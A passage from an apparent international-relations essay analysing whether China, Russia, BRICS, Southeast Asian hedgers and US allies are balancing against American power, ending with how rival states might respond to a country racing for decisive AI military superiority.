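Trade between China and Russia matters far more to Russia than to China. In the first ten months of 2026, China traded $242.5 billion in goods with Russia, $522.7 billion with the United States and $769.4 billion with the European Union, according to customs figures in Sputnik's *Russia Ranks as China's 5th-Largest Trading Partner* (2026). Russia accounted for 3.7 per cent of China's total trade, and the United States and European Union together accounted for almost 20 per cent. China accounts for roughly a third of Russia's trade.

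Trade with Russia was 32 per cent higher than a year earlier, but this does not measure how much more the two economies depended on each other, because oil prices had also risen. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported that in October China paid 41 per cent more for imported oil from all suppliers than a year before, although it bought 13 per cent less. In 2025 trade with Russia had fallen by 6.9 per cent, partly because oil was cheaper. The Greek news site Newsbeast also pointed to a 46 per cent fall in Chinese vehicle exports to Russia between January and November, after Moscow raised a charge on the cars, which were entering its market in large numbers.

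China has limited the risks it takes for Russia. In December 2023 Washington threatened to punish foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. Chinese banks began to delay or refuse Russian payments, and in the spring of 2024 China's exports to Russia fell below their level of a year earlier. The Chinese state owns the largest of these banks and let them protect their access to the dollar. Brooks and Wohlforth judge balancing by what a government will give up, and by that standard this episode counts against calling China's trade with Russia balancing.

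Transfers of military technology are better evidence of balancing. In October 2019 Putin said that Russia was helping China build a system to detect missile attacks. Such a system makes it harder to destroy China's nuclear forces in a surprise attack, which Beijing fears most from the United States. Since 2022 technology has moved mainly from China to Russia. American officials estimated in 2024 that China supplied about 70 per cent of Russia's imported machine tools and 90 per cent of its imported microelectronics. These goods also have civilian uses, and Beijing denies arming either side in the war in Ukraine.

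NDTV's *Russians Covertly Trained By China Return To Fight In Ukraine*, a Reuters report from May 2026, describes a military training agreement that Russian and Chinese officers signed in Beijing on 2 July 2025. Under the agreement, which prohibited any publicity, China would train about 200 Russian soldiers and Russia would train hundreds of Chinese soldiers. Reuters also saw internal Russian reports on four courses in China. At one course, about 50 Russians learned to aim mortars using drones.

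Three European intelligence agencies said that about 200 Russians had trained in China and that some later fought in Ukraine. One agency said it had identified a handful of them, but Reuters could not confirm that they had fought. Beijing denied that the training took place (Reuters, *Russia Approved Secret Military Training for China, Sources Say*, 2026). Ukraine's military intelligence said that more than 550 Chinese soldiers had trained in Russia (Zakharchenko and Chiu, *Hundreds of Chinese Troops Trained in Russia*, 2026). Ukraine wants Europeans to see China as a party to the war, so its figure warrants some caution, but it is consistent with the agreement.

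Training in Russia could help China in a war over Taiwan. Kyiv Independent's *China secretly trained Russian soldiers who later fought in Ukraine, Reuters reports* (2026) cites the newspaper's earlier finding that China had sought Russian equipment and training for its paratroopers, who could seize airfields during an invasion.

The two air forces also fly together. On 27 June 2026 Russian and Chinese bombers spent about six hours over the Sea of Japan, the East China Sea and the western Pacific. A Chinese analyst said that China also sent an airborne command post and a refuelling tanker (Global Times 2026, *China, Russia conduct 11th joint strategic air patrol*). American and Japanese fighters intercepted the formation (Satam 2026, *U.S. F-35As and Japanese F-15Js Intercept Massive Russian and Chinese Bomber Patrol*). Flying in formation requires much less trust than fighting under one commander.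 NATO has had a joint command since 1951, but there is no public evidence that China and Russia have one, or a shared war plan.

As Russia's ally, North Korea has gone much further than China. It signed a mutual defence treaty with Russia in June 2024 and within months sent more than 10,000 troops to fight Ukraine, while China has sent no units.

### A delayed coalition, or two regional ambitions?

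On one reading, China, Russia and BRICS are the coalition that neorealists expected, delayed because China and Russia were at first too weak and too dependent on the West. The best evidence is a July 2025 report in the *South China Morning Post*. According to the report, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, told the European Union's foreign policy chief that Beijing could not accept a Russian defeat because the United States might then turn its full attention to China. If the report is accurate, China supports Russia partly to keep the United States occupied, and that part of its support is balancing.

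On the other reading, Russia wants to dominate Ukraine and push NATO back, while China wants Taiwan and fewer American forces near its coast. Each benefits when the other distracts Washington, but neither will give up much to help the other. Their joint documents fit this reading fairly well. PISM's *A Strategic Partnership with Borders* (2025), a Polish study of statements from 2022 to 2025, found closer ties but also discrepancies that pointed to disputes, and the texts drew heavily on Chinese phrases and initiatives. In the October communiqué, Russia called Taiwan an inalienable part of China and backed Beijing's measures to achieve reunification. In the matching sentence, China supported Russia's "territorial integrity" without naming any territory, and it has never recognised the annexation of Crimea.

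The two readings lead to different expectations about a larger war.

| | A coalition against American power | Separate regional aims |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis over Taiwan | Russia sends weapons, shares intelligence and moves its own forces to keep American units in Europe and Japan | Russia sells China fuel, supports it at the United Nations and stays out of the fighting |
| War between Russia and NATO | China supplies finished weapons and threatens Taiwan or Japan to divide American forces | China sells goods with civilian uses, calls for talks and protects its European trade |

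The war in Ukraine has not settled the matter, because American forces have not fought in it. A Chinese attack on Taiwan during a war between Russia and NATO would not settle it either, since China could take the opportunity without planning it with Russia. Joint war plans or an openly acknowledged supply of Chinese missiles would be much better evidence of a coalition. So far the second reading explains most of what the two countries have done, although the missile-warning system and some of the training look like limited balancing.

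Brooks and Wohlforth are right that two regional military powers do not add up to a global one, and therefore cannot balance the United States worldwide. But American forces would face Russia and China in their own regions. If Russia threatened Estonia while China blockaded Taiwan, the United States would have to divide its forces, whether or not either rival could operate in the Caribbean.

### BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation

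BRICS is named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Its other members are Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates, according to Business Today's *BRICS flags unilateral tariffs, non tariff measures* (2026). Some lists have eleven members because they include Saudi Arabia, which BRICS invited in 2023 but which has never clearly said it joined. The group has no founding treaty and no defence obligations.

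At their summit in New Delhi in September 2026, BRICS leaders unanimously adopted a 140-point declaration. *BRICS Declaration 2026* (2026) commits them to "strengthening multilateralism and multipolarity" and to reform of the United Nations. It also records Chinese and Russian support for "a greater role" for Brazil and India, including in the Security Council. This falls short of the permanent seat that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, asked for at the summit. The leaders also criticised unilateral tariffs.

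BRICS members had struggled to agree. In May their foreign ministers failed to issue a joint statement because Iran disagreed with the United Arab Emirates, which hosts American forces and which Iran had attacked that spring. Egypt, another member, has long received about $1.3 billion a year in American military aid. The Emirati and Egyptian governments want more trade and a larger say in world institutions, and BRICS lets them pursue both without giving up American protection or money.

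India's conduct is even harder to reconcile with the view that BRICS is a coalition. In June 2020 Indian and Chinese soldiers fought hand to hand on their disputed border, and at least 24 of them died. India has since bought more American weapons and exercises regularly with the American, Japanese and Australian navies. It has good reasons to want a world with several great powers, but one of those reasons is to keep China from dominating Asia.

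The New Development Bank, which its five founding members opened in Shanghai in 2015, was meant to give them an alternative to Western finance. It mostly finances infrastructure, and Russia holds as large a share of it as China does. But in March 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine and Western governments imposed sanctions, the bank suspended new business in Russia because it raises much of its money on international markets and could not risk losing access to them.

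Plans for payments that avoid the dollar have also moved slowly. The New Delhi summit only encouraged members to keep discussing "practical solutions for cross-border payments" (Business Today, *BRICS New Delhi Declaration calls for dialogue and multilateralism*, 2026). Russia and China have gone further outside BRICS, and Russian officials say the two countries already settle almost all their trade in roubles and yuan. For Russia this is a direct response to American sanctions, and it could count as soft balancing. India has less interest in a payment system that avoids the dollar, since the yuan would probably dominate it. In December 2024, after Trump threatened BRICS with 100 per cent tariffs, India's foreign minister said the country had never favoured abandoning the dollar.

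The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation has a stronger security role than BRICS, with joint exercises and a counter-terrorism centre, but it has become more divided as it has grown. India and Pakistan joined in 2017 and fought each other for four days in May 2025. The next month the organisation condemned Israel's strikes on Iran, a member since 2023, and India publicly dissociated itself from the statement. When the United States attacked Iran in 2026, no other member of either group fought for it.

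### Has unipolarity ended?

Even without a coalition, China may have grown strong enough to end unipolarity. Lind (2024), in *Back to Bipolarity*, argues that it has. She objects that people often debate whether China will overtake the United States without saying how strong a country has to be to count as a great power. To find a threshold, she starts with the states scholars agree were great powers between 1820 and 1990. She uses them to check common measures of power and to see how far behind the leading state a great power could be.

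Many states have competed with a leading state that was far ahead of them, some with only a quarter or a third of its GDP. The Soviet Union occupied American strategists for four decades although its output never exceeded about 44 per cent of America's. China's output was about 65 per cent of America's in 2024 at market exchange rates. Lind concludes that China has passed the Soviet peak on most measures and that the international system now has two poles. She leaves out Japan and Germany, which have great-power economies but seem unlikely to build great-power armed forces. India and Russia are close to her economic thresholds but far below the military one.

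Brooks and Wohlforth measure power by who owns advanced technology and who can fight anywhere in the world, because they consider GDP and military budgets outdated measures. They report that in 2021 the United States earned $125 billion from foreigners' use of its intellectual property, and China less than $12 billion. American companies took 53 per cent of global profits in high-tech industries, and Chinese companies 6 per cent. They also counted 13 types of equipment that let a country control the open sea, the air and space, such as nuclear submarines and heavy transport planes. China had less than a fifth of the American level in eight of them, and more than a third in only two. On this evidence they call the international system "partial unipolarity".

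They also distrust China's economic statistics, and cite an estimate, based on satellite images of night-time lights, that its growth has been about a third slower than officially reported. But Lind's conclusion does not depend on the exact figure. Even if China's economy had been a third smaller in 2024 than the official data say, it would still have been about 43 per cent as large as America's, almost the same proportion as the Soviet economy at its peak.

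The two sides disagree mainly about what makes a country a pole. Lind requires the ability to compete seriously with the leading state, while Brooks and Wohlforth require something much closer to global military parity. Their standard is hard to apply to the early Cold War, which they regard as bipolar, because the Soviet Union of 1950 had no aircraft carriers and could not have contested the Pacific. They answer that it had a huge army in the middle of Europe, next to some of the world's most valuable industry, while China is hemmed in by islands that American allies hold. This distinction is reasonable, but it makes polarity depend on geography as well as strength, and China also has very valuable industry nearby in Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

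*Underestimating China*, a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article by Kurt Campbell and Rush Doshi, who both worked on Asia policy under Joe Biden, is perhaps the strongest recent addition to this debate. It stresses that China has about twice America's manufacturing capacity and can build vastly more ships, which would matter in a long war once both sides had used up their first weapons. The Iran war supports this argument, since the United States needs at least five years to replace some of the interceptors it fired. Profits and royalties, which Brooks and Wohlforth emphasise, would do little to shorten that time. Campbell and Doshi concluded that the United States can match China only by combining its industry with its allies'. If they are right, America's position depends heavily on keeping those allies.

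### A balance without fear

In 1993 Waltz named China as a likely future great power, so China's emergence as a second pole would confirm part of his forecast. It would support his explanation only if fear of American power, and not just economic growth, had made China strong.

On the figures given earlier, China's military spending rose from 9 to about 31 per cent of America's between 2006 and 2024. Its output at market rates rose from 20 to about 65 per cent of America's, a 3.25-fold increase. If its military spending relative to America's had risen by the same factor, it would have reached about 29 per cent. Faster economic growth therefore accounts for roughly 20 of the 22 percentage points.

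The calculation cannot show what China would have spent if it had not been worried about the United States. If, for example, it would have spent 1.5 per cent of GDP on defence instead of 2 per cent, a quarter of its military budget would count as balancing, and the share would be higher for its anti-ship missiles and new nuclear silos. Without that quarter, China would still have spent about 23 per cent as much as the United States in 2024, more than twice its relative level in 2006. China can therefore be balancing seriously even though most of its rise has another cause.

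Some Chinese leaders surely saw growth as a way to resist American power, and Waltz's defenders could say that this was why Beijing wanted it. But Waltz himself expected China to become a great power without trying very hard, so his forecast was more about China's growth than about its fear of the United States.

The timing also fits Waltz's theory badly. China and Russia had most reason to fear concentrated power in the 1990s, when the American lead was greatest, but they cooperated least then. They drew closer as China narrowed the gap and as Washington sanctioned Russia and restricted China's access to technology. Wohlforth would expect states to become bolder when resistance looks less hopeless, and Walt would expect them to respond to hostile acts. Waltz's reasoning also implies that Japan and Australia would join the weaker side, but they have moved closer to the United States because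 they are more worried about China.

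## Hedging in Asia, and among American allies since 2025

Most Southeast Asian governments have kept more distance from the United States than Japan and Australia have. They trade heavily with China, let American warships visit, and avoid saying which side they would take in a war. Since 2025 some American allies have also begun to hedge, after Washington put tariffs on their goods and demanded territory from one of them.

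### What counts as hedging

Kuik (2021), in *Getting hedging right*, defines hedging as seeking insurance when both the stakes and the uncertainty are high. A hedging government avoids taking sides and adopts opposite measures towards the competing powers, so that it has a fallback whichever one prevails. It might defer to China on some issues and sign profitable deals with it, while arming itself and building defence ties with China's rivals.

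In *Southeast Asian Strategies toward the Great Powers* (The Asan Forum, 2016), Evelyn Goh describes hedgers as cultivating a middle position between two great powers to avoid choosing one at the other's obvious expense. In her account, these governments also help to keep American forces in the region as a counterweight to China. If she is right, they had a reason to preserve the American lead rather than balance against it.

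Lim and Cooper, in *Reassessing hedging*, define hedging more narrowly. They exclude activities that involve no security trade-off, which rules out most trade and diplomacy. In their view, a state hedges when its signals leave the great powers unsure how far it shares their security interests. The state gives up some protection to keep its independence.

The definitions lead to different lists of hedgers. Haacke, in *The Concept of Hedging and its Application to Southeast Asia*, compared several studies from the 2010s and found that only Singapore was on every list.

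| | Goh | Kuik | Lim and Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Hedger | Heavy hedger | Hedger |
| Vietnam | Weak hedger | Heavy hedger | Emerging American partner |
| Malaysia | Hedger | Light hedger | Emerging American partner |
| Philippines | American ally | Moving towards light hedging | Resolute American ally |

Kuik's view of the Philippines reflects the presidency of Rodrigo Duterte, who courted China after 2016. The disagreement over Malaysia and Vietnam is more about definitions, because Kuik counts economic and diplomatic measures while Lim and Cooper mostly do not.

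Haacke proposes that states hedge against a risk, meaning possible harm, and balance against a threat that their leaders already recognise. He looks at how leaders describe the danger, what their new weapons and exercises are for, and whether they leave it unclear which side they would join if the danger grew.

These tests also help distinguish hedging from ordinary trade and from indecision. A country that sells rice to two rivals because both pay well is just trading, but one that keeps a more expensive second supplier in case the first cuts it off is hedging. An undecided government may also send mixed signals, and Goh allows that hedging can result from incoherent policy. Haacke's requirement that leaders pursue hedging deliberately seems better, since otherwise any incoherent policy would count as a strategy.

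### Singapore and Vietnam

Singapore began hosting an American naval logistics command after the United States lost its Philippine bases in 1992, and in 2001 it opened a naval base that can berth American aircraft carriers. In September 2019 it extended American use of its bases until 2035, and a month later it expanded a defence agreement with China. China is Singapore's largest trading partner, and the two countries upgraded their free-trade agreement in 2018.

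Singapore has put up with unfavourable treatment from both China and the United States. In 2016 its prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong, defended an international ruling against China's claims in the South China Sea. That November the authorities in Hong Kong seized nine Singaporean armoured vehicles on their way home from exercises in Taiwan, but Singapore kept training there. In April 2025 the United States put a 10 per cent tariff on Singapore's goods despite their free-trade agreement. The new prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that this was not how one treats a friend, but Singapore kept its bases open to American forces.

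Lee had also said that a small country could not survive if rules did not matter. By Haacke's first test, this sounds more like recognizing a threat than a risk. Singapore clearly favours the United States militarily, since it gives China no comparable access to its bases. It looks most like a hedger if we include its economic ties with China.

Vietnam keeps more distance from the American military. It fought a border war with China in 1979, and the two countries dispute islands in the South China Sea. Vietnam's military spending rose by 128 per cent after inflation between 2005 and 2014, and it ordered six submarines from Russia. Yet in 2016 Goh reported that Vietnam allowed American warships only one port visit a year. It has since relaxed somewhat, and an American aircraft carrier visited Da Nang in 2018.

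When China placed an oil rig in May 2014 in waters that Vietnam claims, Vietnam joined an American-led initiative against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. It also kept talking to China through Communist Party and military channels until the crisis eased. In September 2023 Vietnam gave the United States the same diplomatic rank as China, and three months later it hosted Xi Jinping and agreed to build a "community with a shared future" with China.

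Vietnam sells a large share of its exports to the United States and makes many of them from Chinese parts, so its economy depends on both countries. In July 2025 Donald Trump announced a 20 per cent tariff on Vietnamese goods and a 40 per cent tariff on goods shipped through Vietnam from elsewhere, mainly China. Vietnam can turn to the United States for help against Chinese ships, but it has no equally large market to replace the American one.

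By Brooks and Wohlforth's standard, Vietnam's submarines probably count as balancing against China, since Vietnam would have had much less use for them if it were not trying to counter China. A hedging strategy can therefore include some balancing, though Vietnam's was not against the United States.

### What Southeast Asian elites think

*The State of Southeast Asia* (Lin, Martinus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,008 people from the eleven members of ASEAN, the region's association of states, between 5 January and 20 February 2026. Of these, 52 per cent said ASEAN should choose China over the United States if it had to align with one of them. The figure was 47.7 per cent in 2025 and, according to Malay Mail (2026), 50.5 per cent in 2024.

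| Would choose China (per cent) | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 72.2 | 80.1 |
| Singapore | 47.1 | 66.3 |
| Vietnam | 26.5 | 40.8 |
| Philippines | 13.6 | 23.2 |

Only 6.3 per cent of respondents thought ASEAN had to choose between the United States and China, while 55.2 per cent wanted it to become more united and resilient. More than half named American leadership under Trump as a top geopolitical concern. Even so, slightly more respondents trusted the United States (44 per cent) than trusted China (39.8 per cent), and more worried about China's growing influence than welcomed it.

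The researchers recruited officials, academics, business people, journalists and staff of private and international organisations without random sampling, so the survey does not measure public opinion. They gave each country equal weight, so about 66 people from Timor-Leste counted as much as 246 from Singapore. Timor-Leste was also new to the regional average, but without it China would still have led with 51.4 per cent. The fieldwork ended eight days before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, so the results do not reflect reactions to the war.

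### When hedging stops working

Suppose a small state gains 10 if it sides with the rival that eventually prevails and nothing if it sides with the other. If hedging brings 6 either way, the state should hedge unless it thinks one rival has more than a 60 per cent chance of prevailing. But if both rivals punish neutrality, so that hedging brings only 4, the state does better on average by siding with whichever rival seems likelier to win, since even equal odds give it an expected gain of 5. A cautious government might still hedge to avoid the worst outcome.

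The United States has recently made hedging harder. In October 2025 Malaysia signed a trade agreement with a clause that could require it to match American trade restrictions imposed for security reasons. In January 2026 Canada agreed to admit up to 49,000 Chinese electric cars a year at a low tariff in return for better access to the Chinese market for its farm goods. Trump then threatened a 100 per cent tariff on all Canadian goods if Canada made a deal with China. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, replied that he was not seeking a free-trade agreement with Beijing.

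Hedging can also fail when one danger becomes urgent. China took control of Scarborough Shoal, a reef the Philippines claims, after a standoff in 2012. In 2014 the Philippines agreed to host large American forces again, on rotation. President Duterte later tried to improve relations with Beijing, but the maritime dispute continued, and in 2023 his successor opened four more bases to American troops. Even in the latest survey, 76.8 per cent of Filipino respondents chose the United States over China.

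### Threats against allies

Walt thought other major powers felt fairly safe partly because the United States did not want their territory. In January 2025, shortly before taking office, Trump refused to rule out using military force to take Greenland, a self-governing part of Denmark, which is a NATO member. He also said Canada should become the 51st state, and in March he put 25 per cent tariffs on many of its goods.

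A year later several European countries sent a few dozen soldiers to Greenland for a Danish-led exercise. On 17 January 2026 Trump announced tariffs on eight of them, including Denmark, that would last until Denmark agreed to sell the island. Four days later he said he would not use force, and he dropped the tariff threat after talks with NATO's secretary-general, Mark Rutte.

These threats are a better test of the benign-intentions explanation than Iraq was, because several of the threatened countries are rich and some could help lead a coalition. The threats bore out Waltz and Layne's warning that intentions can change while power remains. If benign intentions had been the main thing preventing a coalition, these countries should have started to organise one, or at least to reduce their military dependence on the United States.

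### Carney's proposal

Carney spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January, while the Greenland tariffs were still pending. He described a rupture in the international order and urged middle powers to cooperate, saying, "If we're not at the table, we're on the menu." He proposed that they form different coalitions for different problems and that each country also become more self-reliant.

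The clearest results have been in trade. Hindustan Times' *Squeezed by U.S. and China, the world's middle powers are teaming up* reports that Canada expanded its export terminals to rely less on American buyers, while the European Union pressed ahead with trade deals with India and Mercosur, a South American bloc. By May, Canadian firms had gained more access to European public contracts, according to Semafor's *Middle powers chart new alliances, pivoting from US and China* (2026). Rao's *US allies strengthen middle-power ties on fears of longterm isolationism* (2026) reports that in September Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney was open to talks with Washington on ending their tariff war but still wanted to diversify.

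Not all of this is a response to Trump. The European Union reached a trade deal with Mercosur in December 2024, before he returned to office, after about 25 years of negotiations. American tariffs probably made European governments keener to complete it.

Diversification also has limits. The United States bought about three-quarters of Canada's exports in 2024, and Carney wants to double exports to other countries within a decade. If he succeeds and sales to the United States do not change, the American share will still be about 60 per cent.

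### What allied publics feared and what their governments did

In a YouGov poll of January 2025, 46 per cent of Danes considered the United States a fairly big or very big threat to their country, but 86 per cent said the same of Russia. That spring the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries to name the greatest threat to their country. In Canada 59 per cent named the United States, although 55 per cent named it as Canada's most important ally. The most common answer was Russia in most of the European countries surveyed and China in Japan.

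Europeans had become less attached to the United States by November 2025, when the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, commissioned a poll. In the EU countries it covered, 16 per cent of respondents called the United States an ally and 20 per cent called it a rival or an adversary. The most common answer was that it was a necessary partner.

Governments also took steps away from Washington while keeping the ties that would be hardest to replace.

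| | Steps towards independence | Continued reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Chose Franco-Italian air defences over American ones in September 2025 | Ordered 16 more American F-35 fighters a month later |
| Canada | Joined the EU's defence loan programme in December 2025 | Defends its airspace through a joint command with the United States |
| Germany | Discussed protection by French and British nuclear weapons | Hosts American nuclear bombs and is buying F-35s to carry them |
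| Britain | Limited some use of bases and sharing of intelligence | Relies on American missiles for its nuclear submarines |

Denmark's choices are the most telling because it had the most direct reason to fear the United States. In June 2025, five months after Trump refused to rule out taking Greenland by force, the Danish parliament approved an agreement giving American troops wider access to Danish bases. A government preparing to defend itself against the United States would be unlikely to have done this, and would also have avoided aircraft that need American spare parts and software.

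Other allies have become less willing to help with particular American operations. Dumbacher reports that British and Canadian officers stopped sharing some intelligence, or attached conditions to it, because of American strikes on civilians in the Caribbean. During the Iran war, officials in France, Italy, Greece, Austria and Switzerland restricted American military flights. These decisions resemble the dispute over Iraq in 2003 more than preparations for a coalition against the United States.

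### A defence pact in Mecca

Some Gulf governments doubted that American protection would work. In September 2025 Israel bombed Hamas officials in Doha, although Qatar hosts the largest American base in the Middle East. Eight days later Saudi Arabia signed a mutual defence agreement with nuclear-armed Pakistan. In November it also signed a defence agreement with the United States.

On 7 August 2026, after Iran had fired missiles at Gulf states for months, Saudi Arabia and Pakistan signed a wider defence pact with Turkey in Mecca. Under the agreement, an armed attack on one member "shall be regarded as an attack against them all" (Breaking Defense, *Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Pakistan ink 'joint defense' agreement*, 2026). A source close to the Saudi military had expected Turkey to stay out, according to an earlier AFP report (The New Arab, *Turkey will not join Saudi-Pakistan mutual defence pact*).

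The pact may be weaker than that clause suggests. PISM's *The Saudi-Turkish-Pakistani Mecca Agreement* (2026) notes that the members published a joint statement but not the pact's text, so outsiders cannot tell what help they owe one another. Turkey announced regular meetings of ministers and military chiefs, joint exercises and shared weapons production, according to Reuters' *Turkey lays out plans for defence pact with Pakistan and Saudi Arabia* (2026). But observers in DW's *Which country is the new Mecca defense pact targeting?* (2026) doubted that the members would fight for each other and thought the aim was to keep Iran and Israel from dominating the region.

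The pact could make its members less dependent on Washington without being directed against it. Lowy Institute's *The Mecca pact redraws the Indo-Pacific's western edge* notes that all three members keep long-standing ties with the United States but no longer want to rely entirely on one protector. Turkey said the pact would not replace its existing alliances. Burcu Ozcelik, quoted in RUSI's *Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Pakistan sign defence pact in Mecca* (2026), thought it suited Washington's wish for regional states to carry more of the burden. Saudi Arabia would need the pact less if the United States became a more reliable protector, which is the opposite of what we would expect if it were balancing against American power.

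### Early balancing, or insurance against abandonment?

Europe's military budgets do not show which of these motives matters more there. NATO's European members and Canada raised defence spending from about 1.4 per cent of GDP in 2014 to about 2 per cent in 2024, mostly in response to Russia. In June 2025 NATO members agreed to aim to spend 5 per cent of GDP by 2035, including 1.5 per cent on related areas such as infrastructure. Trump had demanded that figure, so a European government could adopt it to please Washington, to prepare for an American withdrawal, or both.

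The protection European governments seek from one another is better evidence. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, confirmed in early 2026 that Berlin was discussing French and British nuclear protection, which would replace an American guarantee against Russia. Sweden wanted to join the talks. Merz and Rutte were both more worried about losing American protection than about being threatened by American power. Merz warned against hastily writing off the partnership with Washington, and Hindustan Times reports that Rutte told members of the European Parliament who thought Europe could defend itself without the United States to "keep on dreaming".

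The case that allies have begun to balance is stronger in trade. Canada is building terminals and seeking customers partly so that future American tariffs will hurt it less. This counts as balancing by Robert Art's test because it gives Canada assets for the next dispute, although they add nothing to its military strength. The exercise in Greenland came closest to a military response, but a few dozen soldiers could not prevent an American seizure and could only make it more embarrassing.

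So the threats changed allied behaviour in the direction Walt would expect, but did not produce a military coalition. His theory can accommodate this, because Russia was nearer to most of Europe than the United States was and had invaded a neighbour. The evidence fits less well with the explanation that other states did not balance because American intentions looked benign, since allies still did not form a coalition when those intentions looked hostile. Their dependence on American weapons and their fear of Russia and China seem to have been enough to prevent one, at least for now. But the test has been short so far. Trump withdrew the Greenland threat within days, and Britain, Italy and Japan do not expect the fighter they are developing together until 2035.

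A larger coalition would also need a shared purpose. A commentary in Financial Express, an Indian newspaper, argues that middle powers are too divided over Ukraine, Gaza and China to bargain together for long. India, Indonesia and Vietnam have strong ties with Russia, which Poland regards as its main enemy. Canada can seek trade with China from a safer distance than Australia or Singapore can. Past coalitions against France and Germany also included unlikely partners, but they agreed on whom they had to stop. This objection is much weaker against the separate coalitions Carney proposed, because Poland and India can benefit from the same trade agreement without agreeing about Russia. They would have to agree about Russia before either could promise to defend the other.

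## What each explanation predicts about decisive AI superiority

American allies that hedge today are reacting to a lead that the United States has held since 1991. A decisive lead in artificial intelligence would be new, and other governments might anticipate it. No state has such a lead, and researchers disagree about whether AI can provide one.

Some people who want decisive AI superiority take the end of the Cold War as their model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which he hoped would lead to an "eternal 1991". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes both phrases as reasons for China and Russia to fear an American AI project. Nobody had a good chance to prevent American primacy in 1991, because it came about through the Soviet Union's collapse, but rivals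 might have years to prevent a state from gaining decisive AI superiority.

### The race, the crossing and the established lead

A country racing for a decisive lead has to build data centres and power plants, buy huge numbers of chips and hire well-known researchers. It can hide some of this work, but not most. Rivals therefore have time to respond, and Brooks and Wohlforth's distinction between stopping a rising power and overturning an established one gives them a reason to act before the lead is established. The more firmly a government believes that nobody could reverse an established lead, the more it should be willing to risk to prevent a rival from gaining one.

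The whole world knew when the Soviet Union broke up, but other governments might not notice when a company finishes training a model that gives its country a decisive lead. The leading country might not know either until it had tried the model against real defences. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, thinks there is no single threshold, because what matters is the gap between the two countries' capabilities. A rival could therefore attack a project that would not have produced a decisive lead, or wait for a clear signal that never comes.

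Resistance to a decisive lead fails by definition, which is the same circularity as in Wohlforth's threshold. The explanations can still disagree about whether other states would try to resist, and about a lead that looks decisive but is not. If other states gave in to such a lead, their compliance would show only that they believed it was decisive.

### How large is a lead of a few months?

People often measure AI leads in months, but how much more capable the leader is also depends on how fast capability grows. Suppose a leading country's AI capability doubles every four months and its rival reaches each level four months later. The leader is then always twice as capable. With a lag of twelve months, or three doublings, it would be eight times as capable. In general, the ratio of the leader's capability to the rival's is 2^(*L*/*d*), where *L* is the lag and *d* is the doubling time.

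If progress is steady and the rival's lag is constant, the ratio of the leader's capability to the rival's stays the same. Suppose capability doubles every four months and the rival is four months behind. If the leader has 100 units of capability and the rival has 50, a year later they have 800 and 400. The difference has grown from 50 to 400, but the leader is still twice as capable. The ratio grows if the rival falls further behind in time or if progress speeds up. If the doubling time fell to two months and the lag stayed at four months, the leader would be four times as capable. AI that does AI research might speed up progress in this way.

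Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. In the invented example, a seven-month lag gives a ratio of about 3.4. But nobody has a scale of AI capability on which doubling the score means doubling military strength.

Chips matter as well as models, because a country with more chips can run more copies of the same AI. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's computing power in clusters of AI chips and China had 15 per cent. With identical models, the United States could have run about five times as many copies as China. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", according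 to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He was defending American export controls, so this is not a neutral estimate.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could be as decisive as the American advantage over Iraq in 1991. He put that advantage at 20 to 30 years of military technology. He expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the usual pace, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress. He thought a lead of a few months might be decisive if AI improved itself quickly enough.

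The comparison with Iraq favors this argument because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and no ally willing to fight for it. Designing a weapon is also quicker than producing it in large numbers, and China has the advantage in production. Aschenbrenner expected robots to multiply factories rapidly, but existing factories would have to build the first robots. He also thought an American lead was uncertain, because China could build power plants faster than the United States and steal its best models. He thought a successful theft could reduce a long lag to almost nothing.

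### The explanations applied to AI

Each explanation for the lack of balancing after 1991 depends on a condition that may or may not hold for AI. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the race and for an established lead.

| Explanation | Condition | During the race | After a decisive lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power gap | The lead is too large to close | Rivals balance, because they can still catch up | They comply |
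| Intentions | Others trust the leader not to abuse its lead | Friendly states accept it and hostile ones resist | The same, until the leader's conduct changes |
| Distance | AI cannot do grave harm from far away | Only neighbours are alarmed | Distant states stay calm |
| Profit from access | The leader shares its AI on good terms | States join the leader's suppliers and customers | They stay, unless it cuts them off |
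| Domestic politics | Governments are divided or short of money | Responses are late and uneven | Unity comes too late |
| Misjudged power | Beliefs lag behind events | Complacency, then sudden alarm | Some submit too soon and others resist too long |
| Nuclear retaliation | Enough warheads would survive an attack | Nuclear states protect their arsenals and need no coalition | They keep their independence, while unprotected states may not |

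If Wohlforth is right about the power gap, or Fiammenghi about the security curve, a leader could face fierce resistance one year and very little a few years later without having changed its intentions. A slow and public race would then be the most dangerous way to seek decisive superiority, because rivals would have the most time in which resistance still looked worthwhile.

Trust in the leader's intentions would have to last much longer than it did after 1991. At the 20 per cent risk per presidential term assumed earlier, the chance that American restraint lasts ten terms is only about 11 per cent, or 35 per cent if institutions halve the risk. An ally that could rearm later might accept those odds, but one facing a permanent lead could not correct its mistake. Waltz's warning that intentions can change applies more strongly here than in 1991. Even so, allies would not necessarily help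 China catch up, since most of them trust China even less.

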